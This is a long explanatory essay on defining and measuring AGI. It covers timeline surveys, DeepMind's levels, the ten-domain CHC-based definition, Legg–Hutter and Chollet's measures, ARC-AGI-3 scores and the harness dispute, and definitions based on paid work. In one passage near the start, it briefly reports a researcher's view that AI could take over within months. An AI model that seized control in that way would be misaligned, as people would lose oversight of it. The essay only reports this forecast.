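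In the most quoted survey from 2025, respondents assessed a method for reaching AGI rather than predicting a date. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, polled 475 people, most of them academics, for a report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Commentators often cite this as evidence against 2027, but someone could reject scaling alone and still expect AGI by 2030 through new ideas. The systems of late 2026 also combine larger models with reinforcement learning, tools and long-running agents, so it is debatable whether they count as "scaling up" what existed in early 2025. The poll does show that most respondents doubted the central assumption in Aschenbrenner's extrapolation.

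Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, was working on AI governance for the US government when he made a personal statement in March 2026, which Wiblin quotes. He judged that events were around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, near the fast end of what he had thought plausible. He gave no median, but said that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends", which means arrival between 2027 and 2030. He argued that no strong quantitative indicator any longer ruled out transformative AI arriving soon, and that forecasters were "flying blind". Several of those indicators had been reassuring only because AI was still far from the top of the scale.

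Christiano's view has since become more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Christiano thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months on the current path, and called for a pause. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who long argued that AI could not do whole jobs until it learned continually from experience, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also says that many people remain skeptical.

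Wiblin shortened his own timeline by about a year during 2026, but he still thinks AGI could arrive in the mid-2030s, partly because nobody knows how wide a range of skills AI needs to do AI research without people. Excellent coding is clearly not enough. Because AI workers are fast and numerous, they may only need to be adequate at the remaining tasks, in which case the extrapolations from coding are about right. But if AI also needs the insight of the best human researchers, those extrapolations leave out the skill that takes longest to develop.

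## Judging generality against the range of human abilities

The most common way to recognize AGI is to compare AI with people, and two such comparisons have shaped the debate most. Google DeepMind's 2023 grid rates a system by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. An October 2025 definition by 33 researchers, led by Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, awards points for each of ten human mental abilities. Every model that either group has rated fell short of AGI, but most of the ratings are old, and the results depend on which people and tests each group chose.

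### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) examines nine earlier definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them. One is to judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so it needn't be conscious or think like a person to qualify. Another is to judge its potential rather than its use in practice, so a law barring AI from practising law wouldn't count against a system that could do a lawyer's work.

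The grid has one column for narrow systems and another for general systems, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The rows are levels of performance, starting with Level 0 for things that aren't AI, such as calculators.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
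| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

"Levels of AGI" rates a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though the system may do much better on some. It rated the best language models of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. Overall, that made them Emerging AGI.

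"Levels of AGI" also places other people's definitions on its grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived is true at the Emerging level. Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, corresponds to Competent. OpenAI's charter definition corresponds to Exceptional, two levels higher.

The paper also requires a general system to handle metacognitive tasks, which involve monitoring and managing one's own thinking. It gives particular weight to learning new skills, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use. The metacognitive tasks also include knowing when to ask a person for help and understanding what people know and want. Physical tasks are not required. A robot body would make a system more general, and the paper allows that a system might need one to learn some cognitive tasks.

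The paper includes no tests for the grid, and it doesn't list the tasks that make a system general or state how many of them a system must pass. The expected share is very high but below 100%, since no person can do everything either. It is easier to show that a system falls short, because a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid's columns treat generality as either narrow or general, with nothing in between, according to *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium of criteria and benchmarks. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. The objection matters for describing the first AGI systems, because the grid would have no accurate place for a system that performed at Expert level on half of all cognitive tasks and failed the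 rest. "Expert Narrow" would understate its breadth, and its rating as a general system would depend on the tasks it fails.

### How the authors have rated systems since

The September 2025 version of *Levels of AGI* renames Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", and still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". It keeps its 2023 assessment of language models, and individual models don't appear to have been rated again since. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) applies the Emerging rating to the systems of about 2024 as well.

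In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the 2023 rule, wrote in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that the floor of a system's general ability determines its level of AGI. That sounds stricter than the 2023 rule. A system can reach a level on "most" tasks while failing a few, but its floor, taken literally, is the level of its worst ability. The researchers expect AI to stay uneven, and think that systems with high peaks in some fields could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI.

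*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent judgment. Its co-authors include Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both worked on the grid. The paper uses "AGI" for the Competent level and describes current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". This judgment takes recent systems into account, since the paper cites several AI results from 2026, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch. Mathematics was one of the two weaknesses named in the 2023 grid paper, and it has since become one of AI's greatest strengths. But without a standard set of tests, "not yet general enough" remains an expert opinion, and an outsider can't check how large the gap is.

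### The ten-domain definition

Psychologists have measured human intelligence for more than a century, but AI researchers mostly ignored that research when they argued about AGI, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) started from that research in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and the critic Gary Marcus.

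The definition is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which grew out of a statistical method called factor analysis. Researchers give many people many different mental tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at remembering word lists also tend to be good at remembering stories, a single underlying ability may explain both. CHC theory arranges these abilities in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes the version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the AGI definition. His version has general intelligence, which psychologists call *g*, at the top, 16 broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow the theory, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

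Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities, such as touch and movement, and grouped the remaining abilities into ten domains. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | from recognizing letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
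| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
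| Visual processing | interpreting and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain is divided into smaller abilities with their own points. General knowledge has five areas worth 2 points each, including science and common sense. In science, a model earns 1 point for each top mark it gets in the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, up to a maximum of 2. American high-school students take these exams for college credit, and the top mark often puts them in roughly the top fifth. In common sense, a model gets both points if, without web search, it scores above 85% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and above 80% on a test of moral judgment. Otherwise it gets none.

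The published tests are mostly a guide for graders. Good marks count only if the model hasn't memorized the answers and still succeeds when the questions are reworded. Graders may also use better tests when they become available, so two careful graders could give the same model somewhat different totals. The paper accepts this and says readers can decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable.

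GPT-4 scored zero in four domains: on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage, visual processing and auditory processing. GPT-5's only zero was in memory storage, where a typical task is to recall the name of someone the user introduced the day before. The paper calls this a form of amnesia. GPT-5's next lowest score was 3%, for speed, because it handled images and sound slowly. It also got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, and none of the 3 for reasoning about shapes and scanning complex images.

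GPT-5 missed 43 points, 22 of them in the three memory domains, so its total depends a good deal on how many domains Hendrycks and colleagues gave to memory. If they had counted memory as one domain and averaged the three scores, GPT-5 would have scored about 65% and GPT-4 about 29%. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and recommend reporting the whole profile with the total because very different profiles can produce the same total.

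There seem to be no published scores for models released in 2026. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. GPT-5's score of 57% is more than a year old, so it's a poor guide to what current systems can do. But the mathematical discoveries of 2026 would barely raise that score, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. A newer model could score higher only by improving in the other domains, mainly memory, vision, hearing and speed. When Hendrycks and colleagues published the definition, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

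### Google DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a more detailed scheme that could eventually supply the tests missing from its grid. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

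These faculties divide abilities differently from the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. Knowledge comes under memory, while reading, writing and mathematics are spread over several faculties. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in the domains of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, so it might look weaker in a profile that gives the DeepMind faculties equal prominence. Speed isn't a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but the DeepMind researchers want evaluators to measure it separately.

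One proposal is to test a system on many tasks for each of ten faculties, using questions its developers have never seen, and to have an independent group check the tasks and results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would give, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with at least some real-world work. One at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at everything tested.

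The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones. When it came out, few good tests existed for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many tests of other faculties were public, so models could have trained on the answers. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build new tests.

### A typical adult or a specialist

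A system can rank near the bottom or near the top of the human range depending on which people it is compared with. Suppose that 5% of adults can translate from Japanese into English, and that an AI translates better than a tenth of them. On DeepMind's 2023 grid it falls far short of Competent, which requires beating half of the skilled adults. Among all adults, though, it ranks above the 95th percentile, because it also beats the 95% who can't translate Japanese at all. The two rankings are nearly the same for abilities that almost everyone has, such as following a conversation. Comparison with specialists is therefore strict mainly on professional tasks, which also account for most of the economic value at stake in the 2027 forecasts.

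In their paper on uneven profiles, Morris and colleagues compared Google's Gemini models with people on two tests. In the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, which put it in roughly the top 3%. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64%, which put it in about the bottom 16%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the puzzles. The human mathematics scores came from people skilled enough to enter the contest, but the paper describes the puzzle scores only as a human average. If both comparisons had used ordinary adults, the model's lead in mathematics would have been far larger and its profile more uneven.

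The main schemes compare AI with different groups of people. The 2023 grid uses people who already have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, to capture the full human range while including abilities that people develop through education. Morris and colleagues think average adults make a useful general benchmark, but specialists are more relevant where safety or money is at stake. For example, it makes sense to compare an AI with expert programmers when judging whether it could break into computer networks.

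Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a well-educated adult, not the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults. Yet a perfect score requires top marks in several sciences and humanities, solutions to competition problems in algebra and geometry, and a good sense of rhythm. Few graduates could manage all of that, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, a higher standard than having a degree. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without them, nobody can say how far below 100% a typical graduate would score.

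Any standard that requires adequate performance in every area is harder to meet than it sounds, even if "adequate" only means matching the typical adult. If people's scores in the ten DeepMind faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, but even with a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in 11 would do it. An AI that passed would be more consistent than most people, so failing in one or two faculties doesn't by itself make an AI less general than an ordinary person. Completely lacking an ability that nearly everyone has, such as remembering yesterday, is much stronger evidence that it is less general.

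The definition of Competent has also loosened in use. In 2023 it meant matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which no individual could do, since nobody is a competent translator, accountant, chemist and programmer at once. Genewein and colleagues describe the same level as roughly the intelligence of a single median human. Even by that much easier standard, they judge that current models lack the breadth to count as AGI.

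### Whether human tests work on machines

One question in the ten-domain definition is how many r's there are in "raspberry". It tests reading in a child. A language model doesn't see letters, because software first splits the text into chunks, often whole words, and turns each chunk into numbers. The question therefore tests whether the model has learned how its chunks are spelled. GPT-4 got no credit for this ability, even though it earned full marks for writing essays. That combination, which would suggest a strange brain injury in a person, is a side effect of how the model receives text. Burnell and colleagues list direct perception of text as a separate ability that people don't have.

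Psychologists can use short tests because human abilities come in clusters. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards can probably do other things that involve holding information in mind. The clusters in CHC theory come from people's test scores, and AI abilities may not cluster in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that the abilities of AI systems are highly correlated with the computing power used in training. Larger models therefore tend to be better at many things at once, but this doesn't show that a model which passes one memory test can do the other things that a person with the same score could.

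Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned in 2023 that tests from psychology may not measure the intended ability in a machine, and said researchers should check this before using them. In the 2026 paper on uneven profiles, Morris and colleagues added that focusing on human-like abilities can lead researchers to overlook skills that only machines have. They suggest instead comparing systems by practical skills, such as coding and writing, or by the work people use AI for. But the list of practical skills could run to thousands, and both the skills and the uses will change as AI spreads.

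Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing many narrow abilities separately, so that strength in one can't mask weakness in another. They recommend rewording questions and adding similar ones, in case a company has trained its model on the test. They also treat success on any one dataset as evidence, but usually not proof, that a model can do the task. These precautions deal well with memorized answers, but they don't establish that abilities cluster in a machine as they do in a person. The safest reading of a score is therefore that the model can do the things it was tested on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways to settle claims about AGI, makes a similar distinction. It rates the definition highly for its century of test construction and its clearly specified comparison group. But CHC theory's independent origin supports only the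 theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose how to adapt the tests, weight them and set the pass mark.

The two groups disagree most clearly about tools. Many AI products make up for poor memory by keeping long documents in the model's working context or by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. A person with amnesia who keeps a diary still can't form new memories. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and people use them together anyway. They acknowledge that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web. At a minimum, they would give the human participants the same tools.

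For predicting what AI will be able to do, the DeepMind approach seems more useful, because a workaround that succeeds reliably is as good as the real ability. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that workarounds for memory fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The evidence since then is mixed. Agents' success on METR's week-long software tasks suggests that the workarounds are more effective than Hendrycks and colleagues expected. But agents finish those tasks faster than people do, and the tasks are self-contained, so they don't test whether an agent can remember last month's mistakes and each client's preferences, as an employee does.

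Even a valid test of a mental ability may be a poor guide to performance at work. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complex dealings with people, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate these links. They also want companies to test a system on the actual job before deploying it. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures human-level cognition and doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

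## Judging generality by how a system learns unfamiliar tasks

A system that passes every test its developers prepared it for can still fail at a task nobody anticipated. Some researchers therefore judge generality by how well a system learns new skills, regardless of the skills it already has. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this view a mathematical form in 2007, and François Chollet, who also created the ARC-AGI series of tests, gave it another in 2019. On the latest version of ARC-AGI, the best official score rose from 0.5% to 100% between March and November 2026.

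### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence as its performance across every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of tic-tac-toe or a simulated stock market. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

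π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments, and μ is one of them. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit.

An environment that needs a 20-bit program therefore has a weight of about one in a million, and one that needs 30 bits about one in a billion. Doing well in the 20-bit environment counts as much as doing equally well in 1,024 of the 30-bit ones. The chess computer Deep Blue would score almost nothing, because chess adds only one tiny term to the sum. An agent that learned even moderately well in most simple environments would score far higher.

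Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The weights matter in practice because most of what people want from AGI, such as running a company, involves environments so complicated that the formula gives them almost no weight.

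Nobody can compute the formula exactly. Finding K(μ) requires proving that no shorter program simulates the same environment. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A longer search may find a shorter program, but it can't prove that none remains. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and K depends on the programming language. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and say that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test. A real test has to use a sample of environments, so the result depends on who picks the sample.

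### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, doesn't try to cover every possible environment. He argues that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence, and that the two should start from similar prior knowledge. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In outline, his formula averages the following ratio over those tasks:

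(skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how far the final test differs from anything the system has practiced.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game, and both end up winning 80% of their games against the same opponents. Neither knew anything useful at the start, but System A practiced for 50 games and System B for 5,000. They would score equally on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition A is 100 times as efficient at learning this game. If A's developers had programmed in strategies worth 4,950 games of practice, the two systems would be equally efficient, because the definition counts built-in knowledge along with practice and the total would be 5,000 games for each.

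On this view, high skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Joscha Bach makes a related complaint that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. A company buying an AI accountant would have similar doubts, because it cares about the quality of the accounts and hardly at all about how many examples the system learned from. Learning efficiency matters most for tasks that nobody has prepared the system for.

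Chollet's formula is also hard to apply to a real model. Outsiders don't know what a company trained its model on, and nobody has a good way to measure how much of that training is relevant to a given task. The ARC-AGI tests partly avoid this problem by using puzzles where prior knowledge shouldn't help much.

### The first two ARC-AGI tests

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, has a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. A person needs about 30 seconds per puzzle and only basic ideas about objects, shapes and space. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in each puzzle, so people need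 about five minutes.

The best language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

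ARC Prize suspects that practice accounts for some of this progress. A company can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few real ARC puzzles would be unfamiliar to the model. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or which color each number stands for. The model's reasoning still used the correct colors. It had evidently encountered a lot of ARC data in training, whether or not Google intended it to.

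### What an ARC-AGI-3 game requires

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on any cell, and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. In one game, the player has to discover how to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

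The player must explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different from existing video games and from each other. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition.

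ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on the first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true in that sense, but it doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

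The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and an unfinished level scores zero. In an earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organization hoped that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. It covers only part of Chollet's ratio, however. Actions measure the experience a model needs during the game, and the score ignores everything it learned in training.

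### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In a five-level game, the first level is a tutorial worth one fifteenth of the total. An AI that completed only the tutorial in every game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored about 6.7%. The models of March 2026 were failing most of the tutorials or wasting many moves on them.

ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the "provider adapter", uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarize long histories. This table gives the main results on the semi-private games. Scores from before September come from the official harness of the time, which was minimal like the current standard one.

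| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. In November, Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower figure of 79% for Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's own results table doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter, because the standard score is much lower.

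The progress came from a handful of large models. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently a model can be good at unfamiliar grid puzzles without being good at unfamiliar games, even though Chollet designed both tests to measure the same kind of learning.

### Whether the harness is part of the system

The dispute over harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI. Bigio and Sanders found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read a list of its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When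 Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

OpenAI concluded that a benchmark rarely measures a model in isolation. It uses the two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, so a test without them gives a poor idea of what customers get.

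ARC Prize kept the harness minimal because a harness can contain a good deal of its designers' own intelligence about how to play. Before the launch, ARC Prize tried harnesses that researchers had built around three of the public games. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI won't need such help with each new task. But it also predicts that the most general ideas from harnesses will end up inside the models that companies sell, as step-by-step reasoning already has.

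The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in his reply to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He also acknowledged that testing each company's models with different settings makes comparisons less equal.

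When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize published scores of 99.9% with an adapter and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the higher score. The full results, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, suggest that the adapter doesn't fully explain that score. The model scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort, including none, while its scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The adapter added no information about the games, so the ability to work out their rules must have come from the model. The adapter let the model keep and build on its earlier reasoning.

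The adapter score is the fairer comparison with people, because people who take the test also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. It is also the better guide to what the products can do. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, which would also support using this score.

The standard score still measures how well a model copes when it must decide what to write down and will lose everything else. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so part of the gap may come from an unfamiliar format. But a system that learns unfamiliar tasks well should arguably adapt to an unfamiliar format too, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games with the standard harness. The best models come close to doing so but don't yet. The choice of harness also changes their ranking. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by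 11 points with the standard harness and loses by about two with the adapter.

Results from harnesses that let a model run its own code are harder to compare with human performance. In one such harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote small programs for the maze game, including ones to find routes, predict the patrols and check those predictions against what happened. Writing tools for a new problem is an impressive way to learn it, but the human testers had no computer to program, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

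### Whether a solved test proves general learning

The best evidence that the models learn the games is how few actions they need. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so the model was beating the more successful players. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

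The model needed fewer moves than people but cost much more. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. This gap is weak evidence about learning ability, and prices may fall, but counting only moves leaves out the model's heavy spending.

A more serious doubt is whether the models had practiced on similar games before the test. Under Chollet's definition, a model would earn less credit for the same score if its company had trained it on thousands of them. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes narrow practice less useful. When Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, it completed five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and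 GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that independent tests suggested a narrower improvement, and called targeted training a plausible cause. Anthropic hadn't explained the gain. Without knowing what the leading models trained on, outsiders can't tell how much of their success comes from efficient learning and how much from relevant experience.

Leaked answers are a less likely explanation. ARC Prize sends the semi-private games to the companies' servers. Although the companies agree not to keep them, ARC Prize admits that some could leak over time. But entries in its annual competition run without internet access, and the organizers rank them on games that very few people can access. The winner, Tufa Labs, still scored 72.6%.

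*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another competition system that learns this way, an agent built on an open Qwen model. The agent tries a few moves at a time to test its theories about a game, and saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable programs in files. It doesn't change the model's weights in response to the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its files and current context. It scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard. Reinforcement learning before the test contributed to some of the team's entries, so the doubt about practice applies to this system too.

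The games also cover only a small part of what people learn. Half of the human attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes, so the test can't measure whether a system keeps improving over months in a job, an ability called continual learning. ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers two models that scored below 1%, describes the test as the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Failing such a basic test is good evidence of a serious weakness, but passing it doesn't prove that a system is general.

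ARC Prize reached much the same conclusion in an article that Chollet reviewed before publication. It judged that GPT-6 Astra had met the standard set by ARC-AGI-3 and had made meaningful progress toward generalization, but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". By the organization's definition, an AGI must be able to learn everything people can, and just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals, while many human skills involve neither.

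ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. This follows a year in which Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The organizers cite that proof as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through a problem once someone has stated it formally, though that may be hard to distinguish clearly from invention. The suspicion that ARC Prize moves the goalposts is partly right, because it openly calls the gap between AI and people a moving target and designs each new test around what current models can't do. So while the ARC-AGI series can show that a system is not yet general, a perfect score on any one version can't establish that it is.

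## Judging generality by the work a system can do

Under economic criteria, AGI depends on how much paid work an AI can do as well as the people who do it now, which excludes solving ARC-AGI games. By late 2026, AI was beating professionals at well-specified office tasks and completing about two-fifths of a set of real freelance projects, but two AI systems that ran actual businesses earlier that year lost money.

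### Definitions based on work

The best-known economic definition is still the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person to direct and correct it. "Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify how to measure the work. If a system did only highly paid office work, that work might account for more than half of all wages but much less than half of all working hours.

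Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reads the definition more strictly, to mean that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. When Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best models, he thought this was clearly not yet true. OpenAI now gives the term less prominence. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's new principles, published in April, deal more with the present effects of AI and less with a future AGI.

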